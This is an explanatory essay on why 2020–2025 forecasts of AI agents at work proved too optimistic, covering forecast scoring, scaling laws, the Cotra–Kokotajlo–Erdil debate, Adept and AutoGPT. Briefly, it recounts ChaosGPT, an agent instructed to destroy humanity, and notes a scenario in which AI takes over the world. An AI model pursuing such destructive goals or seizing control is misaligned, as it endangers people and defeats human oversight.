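# Why early-2020s forecasts of AI agents in the workplace were too optimistic

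## What was forecast, and how a forecast of deployment is judged

An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools or software to carry out a task over many steps, with little guidance between them. Between 2020 and 2025, many researchers, executives and journalists forecast that such agents would work beside office staff within a year or two. Outside programming, this took longer than they expected, although AI systems improved on tests faster than several of them had expected.

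In its simplest form, the forecast was that an AI agent would soon be able to fill the role of a colleague helping over a video call. For example, one person shares a screen showing a spreadsheet with a wrong total. The colleague asks what the total should be, notices that the sum stops at row 40 while the data runs to row 41, and either points this out or takes over the mouse and fixes it. Programmers help each other with bugs in much the same way.

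Forecasters rarely described that exact scene, but they predicted its parts. Semafor's *Generative AI will move from hype to actually being helpful* (2023) expected user interfaces to start changing from clicking and typing to talking, perhaps by mid-2024, with AI completing multistep tasks across several applications. In *Agents of action*, Microsoft's AI chief Mustafa Suleyman predicted that in 2025 AI would have learned to see and would start to act on people's behalf. He argued that AI systems need to "see what we see" to grasp what a person is trying to do.

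### From chatbot to colleague

Most people first used this technology through a chatbot such as ChatGPT. These chatbots run on a language model, a program that learns from huge amounts of text to continue the text it is given. In the products of 2023, "you type something in and it types something back", as a forecaster for the university institute Stanford HAI put it. The person then does the work of pasting the suggested formula into the spreadsheet, checking the total, and returning to the chatbot if it is still wrong.

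An agent does that part too. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a system that takes in its surroundings, works out what to do, acts and observes the result, repeating these steps until it reaches the goal or uses up its budget. With the spreadsheet, that means reading the cells, rewriting the formula, reading the new total and trying again if the total is off. The language model inside can be the same one that runs a chatbot, but the software around it gives it tools and memory and feeds the results of each action back in.

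The line between a chatbot and an agent is partly convention. *Perspectives on a Reliability Monitoring Framework for Agentic AI Systems* (2025) does not count ChatGPT by itself as an agent, but it does count a system that takes a research question and does the whole literature review, from searching for papers to summarising them. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a catalogue of agents already on the market, uses a more precise test. An agent must be able to make at least three tool calls (uses of outside software, such as a web search or a file edit) without human direction, which excludes a chatbot that can run only one search before it answers. The user must also be able to state the task in general terms, without step-by-step instructions.

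The colleague on the call also has to be a conversational agent, one that a person directs by talking or typing in an ongoing exchange, so that "no, the other column" changes what the agent does next. Many agents instead get a task in the evening and deliver a result in the morning. The colleague also needs a multimodal model, one that takes in or produces more than text, because it has to process images of the screen and spoken questions.

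The agent must then fix the problem. It can send commands directly to some programs. Where it can't do this, it must rely on computer use, which means operating software as a person does, by reading the screen and sending clicks and keystrokes. The spreadsheet call may require all of these at once, whereas a bug often requires none of them because code and most error messages are text.

### Four things a forecast can be about

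In February 2024 the technology news site The Information reported that OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, was developing an agent that would take over a customer's device. Among other things it would fill out expense reports and enter them in accounting software, by means of the same clicks, cursor movements and typing that a person uses. The launch date was unknown, as Android Authority's *OpenAI's next AI product could be after your job (again)* (2024) pointed out. But suppose a reader of the news had gone further and predicted that "AI agents will do expense reports by the end of 2025". That sentence could mean any of these:

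- In a test or demonstration, an agent can turn a pile of receipts into a correct report (capability).
- Somebody sells an agent for the job (product).
- Staff at ordinary companies hand over their receipts this way month after month (regular use, or deployment).
- People who used to process expenses no longer do so, because the agent does (replacement of human work).

An agent could get nine in ten test expense reports right by the deadline while people at most companies still type in their own expenses. The forecaster would then have been right about capability but wrong about use. Use would lag because the finance department first has to give the agent access to the accounting system, and because someone has to check every report if one in ten is wrong and nobody knows which. Selling such an agent would not by itself mean that companies use it. A Slashdot listing advertises that Claude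 Cowork, an agent for office tasks, turns screenshots into expense reports, which shows that the feature is offered but not how many people use it.

The figures in that example are invented, but real forecasts show the same pattern. *My AI Predictions 2023 − 2026* (2023) predicted that agents would become useful in 2024 for tasks such as filling in forms and working in Excel. In early 2025, its author judged that an agent could do these tasks but "isn't really useful".

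*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report that language models mostly drafted and the researchers checked, draws a similar distinction with three stages: a capability exists, organisations deploy it, and society starts to change. In its example, a computer scientist predicts human-level AI by 2030 and an economist predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045, and both may be right. The middle stage covers both widely used products and workflows. This is too coarse for office agents, because a company can buy a licence for every employee while hardly anyone opens the program.

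The length of the gaps between stages is an open question. Sarma and colleagues note that productivity gains in American manufacturing trailed the adoption of electricity by two to four decades, whereas ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months. The first figure measures the delay between adopting a technology and becoming more productive with it, while the second measures how quickly people tried one. Trying a chatbot also requires far less change than rebuilding a factory around a new source of power.

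The four also don't have to happen in order. A company can sell an agent that doesn't work well, and a developer can use one internally before selling it. *AI Timelines* is a written debate, hosted by Oliver Habryka in November 2023, between the forecasters Ajeya Cotra of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Daniel Kokotajlo of OpenAI and Ege Erdil of the research group Epoch. Kokotajlo expected AI companies to be using AI engineers much sooner than the rest of the economy. Erdil thought that even perfect software copies of a productive human worker would take a few years, maybe as long as a decade, to transform the economy, because people would not start using them straight away.

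### Settling whether it happened

Resolution criteria are the rules, fixed in advance, that determine whether a forecast came true. Even with a deadline, "AI agents will do expense reports" specifies little else. "Half of office staff use an agent weekly by the end of 2024" is better because it adds a threshold and a frequency. It still doesn't specify which country's office staff, whose survey or, most importantly, what counts as an agent. The share would be higher if a chatbot with a search button counted than under the three-tool-call test, and people answering a survey may not know which kind they have.

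A single word can decide whether a forecast is judged correct. *rating my ai predictions* (2023) describes a 90% forecast that said "all" when its author meant "most", so one company's product was enough to make it wrong.

Scenarios are even harder to judge. During the debate, Kokotajlo sketched one in which, by the third quarter of 2024, a general-purpose assistant agent was writing and fact-checking documents while its users did other things. One participant objected that it would be tricky to decide afterwards whether such a scenario had happened, and this proved correct. A reviewer in early 2025 found the sketch somewhat too aggressive for 2024 but could not tell whether Kokotajlo had meant it as his main expectation. Kokotajlo replied that it had been a thought experiment and that his own median forecast was about a year slower.

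Sarma and colleagues observe that forecasting platforms have to choose something they can check, which narrows the target. Narrow targets are easier to reach, so the forecast dates are probably earlier than they would be for the broader outcome people care about. Forecasts about agents are also likely to favour questions about capability, because a developer can publish a test score on the day a model comes out, while measuring regular use takes a survey and several months.

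### Calibration and the Brier score

Calibration is how closely a forecaster's stated probabilities match how often the forecast events happen. Events that a well-calibrated forecaster calls 80% likely happen about 80% of the time. Calibration is a property of a set of forecasts, not of a single one.

The Brier score can be worked out for one forecast or for many. Take the stated probability, subtract the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), square the difference, and average over all the forecasts:

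Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

N is the number of forecasts, pᵢ is the probability stated in forecast i, and oᵢ is its outcome. Scores range from 0 for a perfect record to 1 for the worst possible record, and answering 50% to every question scores 0.25.

Suppose a forecaster gives an 80% probability that half of office staff will use an agent weekly by the end of 2024, and fewer do. The forecaster's score is (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64. A colleague who said 20% would score (0.2 − 0)² = 0.04. If half of office staff had used an agent weekly by then, their scores would have been reversed.

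The squaring gives forecasters a reason to state what they believe. If an event's true chance is q and the forecaster states p, the expected score is (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The forecaster can't change the second term, and the first is zero only when p equals q, so stating a probability above or below q makes the expected score worse. A forecaster who always says 80% will average 0.16 if perfectly calibrated, but 0.52 if the events happen only 20% of the time.

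Both forecasters sometimes miss and score 0.64, the calibrated one one time in five and the overconfident one four times in five. A single miss is therefore only weak evidence of overconfidence. Ten forecasts are a better test, because if the 80% figures were sound and the events independent, five or more misses would occur only about 3% of the time.

Forecasts about agents are hard to judge because they are not independent of one another. Someone who predicted in 2023 that agents would soon be booking travel, filing expenses and answering the office email made three predictions, but all three depended largely on whether agents would become reliable enough to leave alone. If all three were wrong, that is closer to one miss than to three. There are also few settled questions to draw on. Open Philanthropy (2023) had 69 when it analysed AI forecasts on Metaculus, a website that pools many people's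 predictions.

The score also doesn't measure lateness, so an event that comes a month after the deadline counts the same as one that never comes. It doesn't show whether a forecaster expected too much or too little, since 80% on something that doesn't happen and 20% on something that does both score 0.64. It also requires a numerical probability, so it can't be applied to Semafor's "perhaps" or Suleyman's "will".

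### Late in offices, early on tests

The errors in forecasts about agents are odd in their direction, and Cotra's account of her own errors shows this best. In the 2023 debate she said that the year's AI products were roughly what she had expected for 2021, and that since 2020 she had consistently misjudged how well impressive lab results would turn into economic value. Around the same time she launched a programme to fund new tests of agents, with tasks that take experts between fifteen minutes and a few hours. She expected agents to come close to the maximum scores in two to three years.

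In a comment under Habryka's post, she wrote that by early 2025 they looked on course to do it in a year to a year and a half. She also admitted that she had again overestimated how much use non-programmers would get out of agents.

This is one person's estimate. She based the part about tests on published scores and the part about use on her own experience and that of her friends, and she said the lag between test results and use was very hard to gauge. Another commenter disputed even the scores, pointing out that on one set of cybersecurity tasks, the models evaluated solved almost none of the problems that took people more than 40 minutes. Someone else replied that those times came from the fastest professional teams, so ordinary specialists would have needed much longer.

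Erdil, the most sceptical of the three, erred in the opposite direction from the optimists by forecasting too little revenue. He had pictured individual AI companies earning around $30 billion a year in ten years. The early-2025 reviewer put OpenAI's 2024 revenue at $4 billion and, extending the trend, expected it to reach about $30 billion in 2026.

Cotra had also expected agents to manage programming tasks of an hour or more only after an off-the-shelf agent could book flights and reserve restaurants well enough that she would use it herself, but the programming came first.

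## 2020 to 2022: expectations after GPT-3

In May 2020 OpenAI published its paper on GPT-3, a language model more than 100 times larger than its predecessor, GPT-2. Many researchers were unimpressed. In *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* (2022), the pseudonymous essayist Gwern recalled a general view that OpenAI had spent absurd sums for moderate gains on tests. Opinion changed over the following months as people saw what the model could write.

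GPT-3 could attempt a new task from a written instruction and a few examples. Earlier systems usually needed separate training for each task, and nobody can train an assistant in advance for every request that comes up in an office. GPT-3 couldn't see a screen or click on anything, but it produced text, and a lot of software accepts commands as text.

### From bigger models to products

GPT-3 also fitted a pattern. A language model's loss measures how badly it predicts the next word, and the loss falls with size roughly as a power law:

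L(N) ≈ (N₀ / N)^α

N is the number of parameters, the adjustable values inside the model, and N₀ and α are constants that researchers fit to models they have already trained. Each tenfold increase in model size multiplies the loss by 10^−α, as long as training data and computing power grow too. A company could therefore estimate how well a bigger model would predict text before paying to train it. In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, Gwern (2020) thought the course of the decade would depend on how much companies invested in scaling and how fast computing power grew.

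Forecasters also looked at test scores, since predicting words is not itself a workplace task. *Extrapolating GPT-N performance*, another essay from 2020, projected the GPT models' scores to much larger models but warned that the longer extrapolations were shaky.

Enthusiasts gave little weight to GPT-3's failures. *My prediction of AGI in 2021-2023* (2023) looks back on a 2020 Facebook post that put AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do any mental work a person can) one to three years away. The prediction relied on Gwern's maxim that one can prove the presence of an ability but not its absence. Someone would announce that GPT-3 couldn't do a task, and later someone else would find a prompt, a way of wording the request, that made it do the task reliably. The maxim is sound for judging what a model can do at its best, but a forecast about products should have counted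 the failures, because an assistant isn't useful to an office worker who has to hunt for the right wording.

Forecasters on the prediction website Metaculus moved their estimates back and forth on the same evidence. In *Through a Glass Darkly* (2023), the blogger Scott Alexander traced their predicted arrival date for a modest form of general AI, one that could pass the SAT and play video games, among other things. The date was 2055 at first, fell to 2033 after GPT-3, and then gradually rose most of the way back. It dropped sharply again in April 2022, when Google published PaLM, a model much like GPT-3 but trained with more computing power. One forecaster wrote that progress no longer depended on theoretical breakthroughs, since Google could raise its scores on any language test by adding chips. Alexander found the change hard to defend, because PaLM had mostly confirmed what people already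 expected.

Ashish Vaswani helped invent the transformer, the type of network behind GPT-3, and in 2022 he was chief scientist of a new company called Adept. In Tech Brew's *Adept wants to make an AI assistant that just gets you* (2022), he argued that GPT-3 had shown how to build models with many general capabilities, and that Adept could train such models to help people use their ordinary software.

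His argument needs two steps, from lower loss to better test scores and from better test scores to something people use at work. The power law covers only the loss. Scores on many tests did rise with model size, but nobody had a curve relating test scores to use at work, which depends on how often an agent fails and how much damage each failure does. Cotra later said her own forecasts had gone wrong at this second step.

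### Gwern's forecast for the next two years

In May 2022 DeepMind, Google's London AI laboratory, presented Gato, a single network that could play Atari games, caption images, chat and stack blocks with a robot arm. Gwern's essay, published the same month, forecast the next two years. It gave no probabilities to score, but Gwern later added notes on the outcomes of many of its predictions.

Gwern thought scaling would solve video generation next. He considered it already "morally" solved, in that only engineering and scale remained, though these could take a long time. He considered speech further along, with voice synthesis "pretty much solved" and transcription mostly solved except for accents and multilingual speech. Neither assessment covers what a colleague does on a video call, which is to follow speech and a changing screen live and reply without a long pause.

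The item closest to office work concerned "Gato2", an imagined successor to Gato that should be able to write code, chat, control robots, play games and fill in web forms and spreadsheets. Agents that learn by trial and error had been infuriatingly fiddly, but Gwern thought they might turn overnight into something users could adapt to their own tasks. Gwern predicted that outsiders wouldn't get Gato2, asking "why sell commoditized tokens when you can sell employees?" Tokens are the chunks of text that a model processes and that AI companies charge for.

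DeepMind never released a Gato2. Gwern later wrote that ChatGPT's success ended the research, because Google responded by merging its two AI labs and having DeepMind build a competing language model, Gemini. Gwern is an outsider, and even if this account is right, Gato2 might not have filled in forms reliably.

Gwern calls a different item the most important wrong prediction. Gwern had expected large companies to be too afraid of bad publicity to give the public direct access to their models. The companies would use the models behind the scenes, for example to rank search results, and startups would produce the striking applications. ChatGPT came out six months after the essay, and its popularity panicked the large companies into releasing models of their own. Gwern has few regrets about this mistake, arguing that nobody inside or outside OpenAI foresaw the effect of a somewhat better model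 with a convenient web page. The forecast was thus too pessimistic about access to chatbots and, on the more hopeful reading of the Gato2 passage, too optimistic about agents.

Gwern's other notes are mixed. The essay forecast that neural networks would take over the analysis of data tables, which Gwern marks as largely true, and that the largest vision models would stop falling for doctored images, which Gwern marks as not yet proven. The essay also predicted that continual learning, where a model goes on learning while in use, would come naturally. Gwern notes that research still supports this but that it isn't in practical use yet. That is a serious gap for an office agent, as it would be for a new employee who needed the same corrections every week.

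Gwern was pessimistic about self-driving cars. He expected no major progress however good the models became, because driving demands extreme reliability and the companies are cautious and tied to their existing hardware and software. Office work tolerates more mistakes than driving, but offices also have old systems and cautious managers, and Gwern didn't apply the argument to web forms and spreadsheets. The essay does end with a long list of ordinary reasons for delay, such as management cancelling a project, the lawyers taking a year, or the key engineer leaving for a startup. Gwern wrote that most of what people were imagining would happen over ten to twenty years, but that most of it would not happen over two.

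### Kokotajlo's later date

Daniel Kokotajlo had already forecast slower progress in *What 2026 looks like* (August 2021), which described the next five years. He wrote a history of 2022, took it as given, wrote the 2023 that seemed most likely to follow, and so on.

In the story, people in 2022 dream of an assistant that can carry out the instruction "Buy me a USB stick" by searching the web, comparing prices and reviews, and placing the order, but that year's apps aren't much use. In 2023 everybody thinks useful assistants will arrive soon and investors put a lot of money into startups, but most of the new apps don't work. Some start to work in 2024, just as the excitement fades. Developers that year can easily get a model to do something impressive, but for most tasks they can't get it to do an acceptable job every time, because it drifts off task and produces gibberish. Assistants "finally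 work for various serious economic tasks" in 2026, without any visible effect on world economic growth.

Kokotajlo expected very rapid progress in AI. His median date for AGI at the time was around 2029, and in his unfinished chapter on 2027, AI takes over the world. Even so, he allowed five years for an assistant that could be trusted with real work.

Jonny Spicer (2025), in *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far*, graded 35 predictions from the chapters on 2022 to 2024 in about an hour, mostly by intuition. His yearly figures add up to 19 right, 9 partly right or ambiguous and 7 wrong. (His totals row gives the last two as 8 and 6 because of an addition error.) Seven of the nine predictions for 2022 were fully right, but only seven of the 16 for 2024 were. Spicer thought the story was too cautious about capabilities, and some of its dates were indeed too late. *Introducing AI 2027*,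 a later post on Kokotajlo's record, points out that AI beat people at the negotiation game Diplomacy in 2022, three years earlier than the story predicted.

Spicer graded only the chapters before the one in which assistants start to work. Kokotajlo reviewed that chapter when Clara Collier interviewed him for *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (2026). He called 2026 the year of the AI assistant and thought he had, if anything, slightly underestimated how far AI would spread, because the story had hundreds of millions of people talking to chatbots and the real number was in the billions. He admitted to overestimating AI propaganda and how fast companies would build chip factories. He had also expected assistants to be trained on games, but companies trained them on mathematics, coding and web research. One thing he had overlooked was the cost of training on video games,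 since a model has to process many images to follow one.

He assessed his own forecast, and "serious economic tasks" sets no threshold that someone else could check. The billions are also chatbot users, most of whom may never delegate a task. But his date for useful assistants was much closer than the dates of people who expected them in 2023 or 2024.

Kokotajlo was not always that patient. In December 2022, shortly after ChatGPT came out, a sceptic challenged his story in the comments under *Updating my AI timelines*, a post about how its author had come to expect powerful AI sooner. Kokotajlo replied that he expected the USB-stick purchase to work fine by 2024. The sceptic predicted that applications would stay in a "twilight of almost working", with plenty of articles about their promise and little deployment, because a single mistake could do too much damage. A spam filter can get some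 of its many similar decisions wrong, but an AI that orders materials for a factory could halt production by misjudging one purchase. Kokotajlo answered that the programming assistant Copilot was already useful. The sceptic objected that a programmer checks everything Copilot does, so it was a tool for people and did not replace them.

### What AI researchers expected

In 2016 and again in 2022, Katja Grace of the research project AI Impacts surveyed a much larger group, researchers who had published at leading machine-learning conferences. The first survey had 352 respondents and the second about 740. Among other things, she asked when AI would have an even chance of reaching each of 32 milestones. Few of the milestones resemble office work. The closest is to "provide phone banking services as well as a human", which the 2016 respondents gave an even chance of happening by 2022. It hadn't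 happened when Alexander graded the survey in 2023.

| Milestone | Median date, 2016 survey | Median date, 2022 survey | Alexander's grading, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone banking as well as a human | 2022 | 2027 | Not reached |
| Translation as good as a fluent amateur's | 2023 | 2027 | Not reached |
| A high school history essay | 2023 | 2025 | Reached in 2023 |
| Python code for simple algorithms | 2026 | 2025 | Reached in 2021 |
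| New theorems fit for top mathematics journals | 2066 | 2037 | Not reached |

The 2016 forecasts were too early about as often as they were too late. The 2022 forecasts were much less accurate and erred toward being too late. ChatGPT reached five of the milestones three months after the survey closed, though respondents had expected these to take four to ten years. They also predicted that AI would write simple Python code in 2025, but it had already done so in 2021.

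Alexander suspects that many respondents pick a number of years that sounds reasonable and keep giving it. The forecasts for phone banking fit this, putting it six years away in 2016 and five years away in 2022. Across all the milestones, the typical predicted date slipped by three years in the six years between the surveys, half as much as it would have if respondents had repeated the same number of years.

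The wording of a question could shift the answer by decades. Grace asked some respondents when unaided machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and the median answer was 2061. The median was 2138 when the question was about machines that could do every occupation better and more cheaply, and followed a list of particular jobs. Grace regarded the two questions as asking about the same thing. The 77-year gap suggests that many respondents had no settled view and improvised an answer. There is little reason to think they had considered bank call centres more carefully.

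By December 2026 AI systems had proved theorems that met the standard in the table's last row, forty years before the date forecast in the first survey. The phone banking forecast is harder to judge, because the second survey's date is still a year away and the milestone doesn't specify which calls count, or whether a good test result is enough when a bank's own staff still answer the phone.

### Adept

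Adept, a company founded to turn AI models into products, launched in April 2022 with $65 million from investors. Its founding team included seven former members of Google's AI lab, and its chief executive, David Luan, had earlier helped release GPT-3 at OpenAI. Luan described the product to Fortune (2022) as "a universal teammate" that people could ask to do anything they would shamelessly ask of an extra person on the team.

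Businesses could already buy robotic process automation, software that automates clicking and typing, but workers had to document each routine and specialists had to automate it. Adept wanted a single model that anybody could direct in plain language. It planned to train the model through trial and error on common programs, and on tutorials and message boards where people explain how to use them. Tech Brew reported that Adept hoped to have its first customers within a year. Vaswani wanted the models to use a very large range of tools reliably within three or four years and, ideally, to have millions of users by then.

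The first model followed in September. Adept's *ACT-1* (2022) describes a system that ran as an extension to the Chrome browser. It received a simplified version of the web page, chose a button or text field, clicked or typed, and then processed the page again. In one video, a single sentence replaced ten or more clicks in Salesforce, a program for managing customers. In others, the model edited a spreadsheet and combined several tools. Adept had sped up the videos, and a few selected examples can't show how often the model failed. The company nevertheless presented ACT-1 as a first step towards a model trained to use "every software tool, API, and webapp that exists". It predicted that within a few years people would direct computers mostly in ordinary language and the interfaces of 2022 would seem as archaic as landline phones.

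In March 2023, Adept announced another $350 million from investors to build an AI teammate "for every knowledge worker" (Adept, 2023). According to its blog, the company opened access to its experimental tools that November, eighteen months after saying it hoped to have customers within a year. *Grading my 2024 AI predictions* grades as correct its author's January 2024 forecast that Adept's assistant and its rivals would still need a person to check on them at least every 30 seconds, partly because they clicked on the wrong part of the screen.

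On June 28, 2024, Amazon hired Luan and four other co-founders and licensed Adept's agent technology, as Bloomberg's *Amazon Hires Top Executives From AI Startup Adept for AGI Team* (2024) reported. According to a letter to regulators on Senator Wyden's website, close to 66% of employees moved. Adept had raised over $410 million by then, according to Reuters' *Amazon lures cofounders from startup Adept to bolster AI efforts* (2024), and the remaining company turned to products it could sell to businesses immediately. Semafor blamed the soaring cost of training models. Adept may therefore have run short of money before it could fully test its idea, but a product that could work unsupervised for more than 30 seconds would have been easier to finance.

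At Amazon, Luan led a new lab that released Nova Act in March 2025, a model and toolkit for developers to build agents that work in web browsers. The release came near the start of the period Vaswani had named, but browser agents fell far short of agents that could use every program on an office computer. Luan left Amazon after less than two years, and GeekWire reported that four of the five Adept co-founders had gone by then.

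## 2023 to mid-2024: agents expected beside office workers

In March 2023, OpenAI released GPT-4, a more capable successor to the model behind ChatGPT. Millions of people had already learned from ChatGPT that they could give a computer instructions in ordinary language. Within weeks of GPT-4's release, programmers were trying to get it to carry out whole tasks.

### AutoGPT and the first agents

The best-known attempt was AutoGPT, a free program that turned GPT-4 into an agent. The user typed in a goal, and the model pursued it with commands such as searching the web or saving a file. Developers use the term "harness" for a program like this, which connects a model to tools and keeps track of what the model has done.

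Somebody set up a version of Auto-GPT called ChaosGPT and told it to destroy humanity. That November, a participant in Habryka's debate recalled that it had posted some funny tweets and been shut down. The participant thought it lacked strategic judgement and made more mistakes than it could recover from.

Recovery matters more as tasks get longer. Suppose an agent goes wrong on a share e of its steps, and notices and repairs a share r of those mistakes. If the steps are independent, its chance of getting through n steps without an unrepaired mistake is

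P = (1 − e(1 − r))ⁿ

An agent with a 5% chance of error at each of 50 steps succeeds about 8% of the time if it never catches a mistake, and about 78% of the time if it catches nine in ten. Kokotajlo argued similarly, without the formula, that agents could keep making errors as long as they noticed and recovered from enough of them. Cotra agreed, but said the open question was whether this would take four years or longer.

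ARC Evals, a research group now called METR, tested agents more systematically. Cotra recalled that the agents were starting to manage tasks that take a person a few minutes, such as looking something up on Wikipedia or searching through files. On jobs like setting up a Bitcoin wallet, they "kind of 'fell over'". She related this to weak in-context learning, the ability to pick up something new from the text in front of the model without further training. The few examples that seemed to teach GPT-3 translation only showed it which task to do, because it already knew both languages. GPT-4 could pick up some party games from an explanation, but Cotra still considered it well below human level. Weak in-context learning is a serious problem in an office, because a company's approval rules and the quirks of its accounting system rarely appear in public text.

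Other failures were harder to explain. Erdil had seen several reports that GPT-4 could barely play tic-tac-toe. Another participant suspected that text was an awkward way to represent a grid, and that the version of GPT-4 that accepts images would manage. Erdil pointed to a Twitter user who said it didn't, but Erdil hadn't checked the claim himself. This evidence is weak. Still, a spreadsheet is also a grid, and it's hard to delegate work to an agent whose mistakes are difficult to predict.

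### Forecasts for the following year

Some forecasters already expected AI coworkers. *Predictions 2023*, by the market research firm Forrester, predicted that AI would become an "indispensable, trusted enterprise coworker". The first detailed prediction under that headline was the narrower claim that AI would write 10% of the world's code and software tests.

By late 2023, many forecasts included abilities of the colleague on the video call, but separately. Two dated lists of predictions by different people, written in October 2023 and January 2024, covered spreadsheets, web browsers and office assistants in some detail. Neither predicted that within a year people would share their screen and talk with an agent instead of a colleague. The October list has an agent that works in Excel, but doesn't mention talking with it about what is on the screen. Kokotajlo's scenario from the November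 debate has a model that takes screenshots as input, but people mostly leave it to work in the background. Bill Gates predicted agents in meetings, but allowed five years for that to happen.

The October list, *My AI Predictions 2023 − 2026*, is by someone who worked in robotics startups, who gives each guess a chance of roughly 40% to 70% and calls the guesses mostly intuitive. It predicts that agents would handle forms and Excel in 2024 but still fail at tasks that took longer than about half an hour or branched in too many directions. After that they would improve quickly, much as language models had become useful for everyday work with ChatGPT.

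The author later graded 14 predictions for 2024, marking seven as true or mostly true, five as false or mostly false, and two as debatable. That is about what the stated probabilities imply. The successes included better programming tools and free models as good as GPT-4. Four of the five failures concerned things an assistant needs to settle into a job: handling very long documents, having access to every earlier conversation, learning from use, and being useful as an agent at all. In a second review in January 2026, the author decided that the prediction about forms and Excel had come true less than a year late, because products such as Claude for Chrome could clearly do these tasks by then. That review gives no figures on how many people used them that way.

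The January list was more pessimistic about agents. Its author correctly predicted that browser assistants would still need a person to check on them every 30 seconds, but was too optimistic about Microsoft Copilot, an assistant built into office software, and similar tools. The author expected these tools to make office workers 25% faster at tasks of under an hour, mostly menial ones such as writing emails and preparing presentations. The author marked this prediction as incorrect, without citing a measurement, and concluded that test scores had risen quickly while real-world effects came more slowly than expected.

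Other people also expected little from agents. In March 2023, the forecaster who had written "all" instead of "most" predicted, again with 90% confidence, that no product available to the public by the end of the year would be designed to spend its users' money. An assistant asked to buy an egg whisk might put one in the shopping basket, but it wouldn't pay. The prediction was correct. A commenter knew of an AI company that had considered building such a product but quickly dropped the idea because language models were too unreliable. Kokotajlo had expected assistants to handle a similar errand, buying a USB stick, without trouble by 2024.

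Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longstanding critic of language models, predicted that 2024 would end with no robust solution to made-up answers and only "modest lasting corporate adoption". He also predicted no massive advance in the models, and he later rated all his predictions correct. His prediction about adoption held up better than the one about model advances, which is doubtful because OpenAI presented o1 and o3 that year, models that work through a problem at length before answering.

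Forecasts of slower progress are easy to miss in retrospect. A reader complained that *2023 in AI predictions*, a compilation of that year's forecasts, mainly featured people who expected powerful AI soon. The compiler replied that slower progress seemed like the default view, so statements of it hadn't stood out, and then added some. People who thought offices would look much the same in a year had little reason to say so. Collections of old forecasts therefore probably make the period look more optimistic than it was.

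### Four, thirteen or forty years

For the November 2023 debate, Habryka asked Kokotajlo, Cotra and Erdil when AI systems would be able to replace 99% of the jobs people then did fully remotely. Their median answers were 4, 13 and 40 years, respectively. The question was about capability, and Cotra said her own estimates were for when AI systems could replace remote workers, whether or not companies had introduced them everywhere.

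Kokotajlo and Cotra both started from a model that estimates how much computing power it takes to train a sufficiently capable AI and when companies will have that much. Kokotajlo thought that GPT-4 was already good at programming and that AI engineers would soon speed up AI research. Cotra agreed that this was the most likely route to a sudden change. She expected weak in-context learning and erratic behaviour in unusual situations to be solvable, but thought each would take bigger models or more work. She also pointed out that when an event is forecast to be only four years away, almost any uncertainty tends to push the forecast later, because there is little room to move it earlier.

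Erdil gave only a 50% chance that, looking back in thirty years, he would think the computing-power model had captured most of what mattered. If it hadn't, he saw no other clear route to AI that could do these jobs, so he gave a one-in-three chance that it would take more than 75 years. In the world he considered typical, AI would pass for a person in casual conversation, but nobody could put it to work in an ordinary job. It might lose track during a long chain of reasoning or fail to debug complicated code. He also thought AI might win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in five years, but it reached that standard in less than two.

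Kokotajlo wrote a six-stage scenario for discussion, to see which events would change the others' minds. He asked them how likely they would consider AGI by 2027 if events had followed the scenario up to each stage.

| Stage | What happens in the scenario | Kokotajlo | Cotra | Erdil |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (November 2023) | 50% | 20% | 6% |
| 1. Early 2024 | A model better than GPT-4 takes in screenshots and produces clicks and keystrokes | 50% | 28% | 6% |
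| 2. Third quarter of 2024 | Developers train it as a general assistant that people can leave running | 65% | 37% | 12% |
| 3. Early 2025 | A bigger model with a better harness plays some video games decently at the first try | 70% | 50% | 15% |
| 4. Third quarter of 2025 | Many millions of people treat it as a coworker and give it their passwords | 90% | 75% | 30% |
| 5. Early 2026 | The next version does most of the AI research at its own company | 95% | 87% | 95% |
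| 6. Third quarter of 2026 | Superintelligent AGI | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The percentages describe how fast events would move, not the chance of each stage happening. Cotra thought there was about a 25% chance that events would move at least as fast as in Kokotajlo's median forecast, and about a 15% chance that they would move at least as slowly as in Erdil's.

Most of the disagreement among the three was already there at the start, and they would have drawn fairly similar lessons from the same events. When their answers are converted into odds, p/(1 − p), Kokotajlo's rise ninefold between the start and stage 4, from 1 to 9. Cotra's rise twelvefold, from 0.25 to 3, and Erdil's nearly sevenfold, from about 0.06 to 0.43. Over those four stages, each of them made the biggest adjustment when millions of people began treating the agent as a coworker, and a much smaller one, or none, when a model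 learned to click. These were rough answers to a hastily written scenario, and Erdil had to guess what some of the stages meant.

### Why there were so few good products

Cotra thought 2023 had brought only the products she had expected for 2021 because "reality has a lot of detail". She compared the delay to that of self-driving cars, whose vision systems had seemed good enough five to ten years earlier except in rare or hostile situations. Handling those situations had taken bigger models and a lot of tinkering.

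Forecasters often use "schlep" to mean integration work, which is fitting a system into real work and includes giving it access to data, setting permissions, handling errors and training staff. Kokotajlo conceded the point to Cotra, writing, "you are right about this, and I was wrong." He had assumed that at least one company would enthusiastically pursue the fastest route to AGI. He blamed this mistake partly on the planning fallacy, the tendency to underestimate how long a project takes by imagining that its steps will go well, and partly on too much faith that companies seize every opportunity. He now thought that over the next five years, integration work and a lack of conviction at the AI companies might hold progress back more than a shortage of computing power. He moved his forecast by only a few years, and the three continued to disagree about how far to correct for delay.

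They also interpreted the lack of products differently. Cotra thought her repeated mistakes about economic value suggested that much more capable models might still be needed. Kokotajlo thought the models could already do more than anyone had built with them. He said that even if AI progress stopped that day, people would keep building applications and AI would produce vastly more economic value by 2030. When another participant doubted that the increase would be a hundredfold or more, Kokotajlo conceded that a hundredfold was probably the upper limit.

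Programming offers some evidence for both views. On SWE-bench, a test that uses real bugs from software projects, GPT-4 solved 2.8% of the problems when given only the relevant files and 22.4% with a harness built for the job, according to figures collected by the October list's author. The model hadn't changed, so the first figure greatly understated what it could do. But even with the harness, GPT-4 failed to solve more than three quarters of the problems, and a newer model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, reached 53% by the end of 2024. Office agents needed both better models and more integration work, and in 2023 it was very hard to know how much of each.

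### The scenario compared with events

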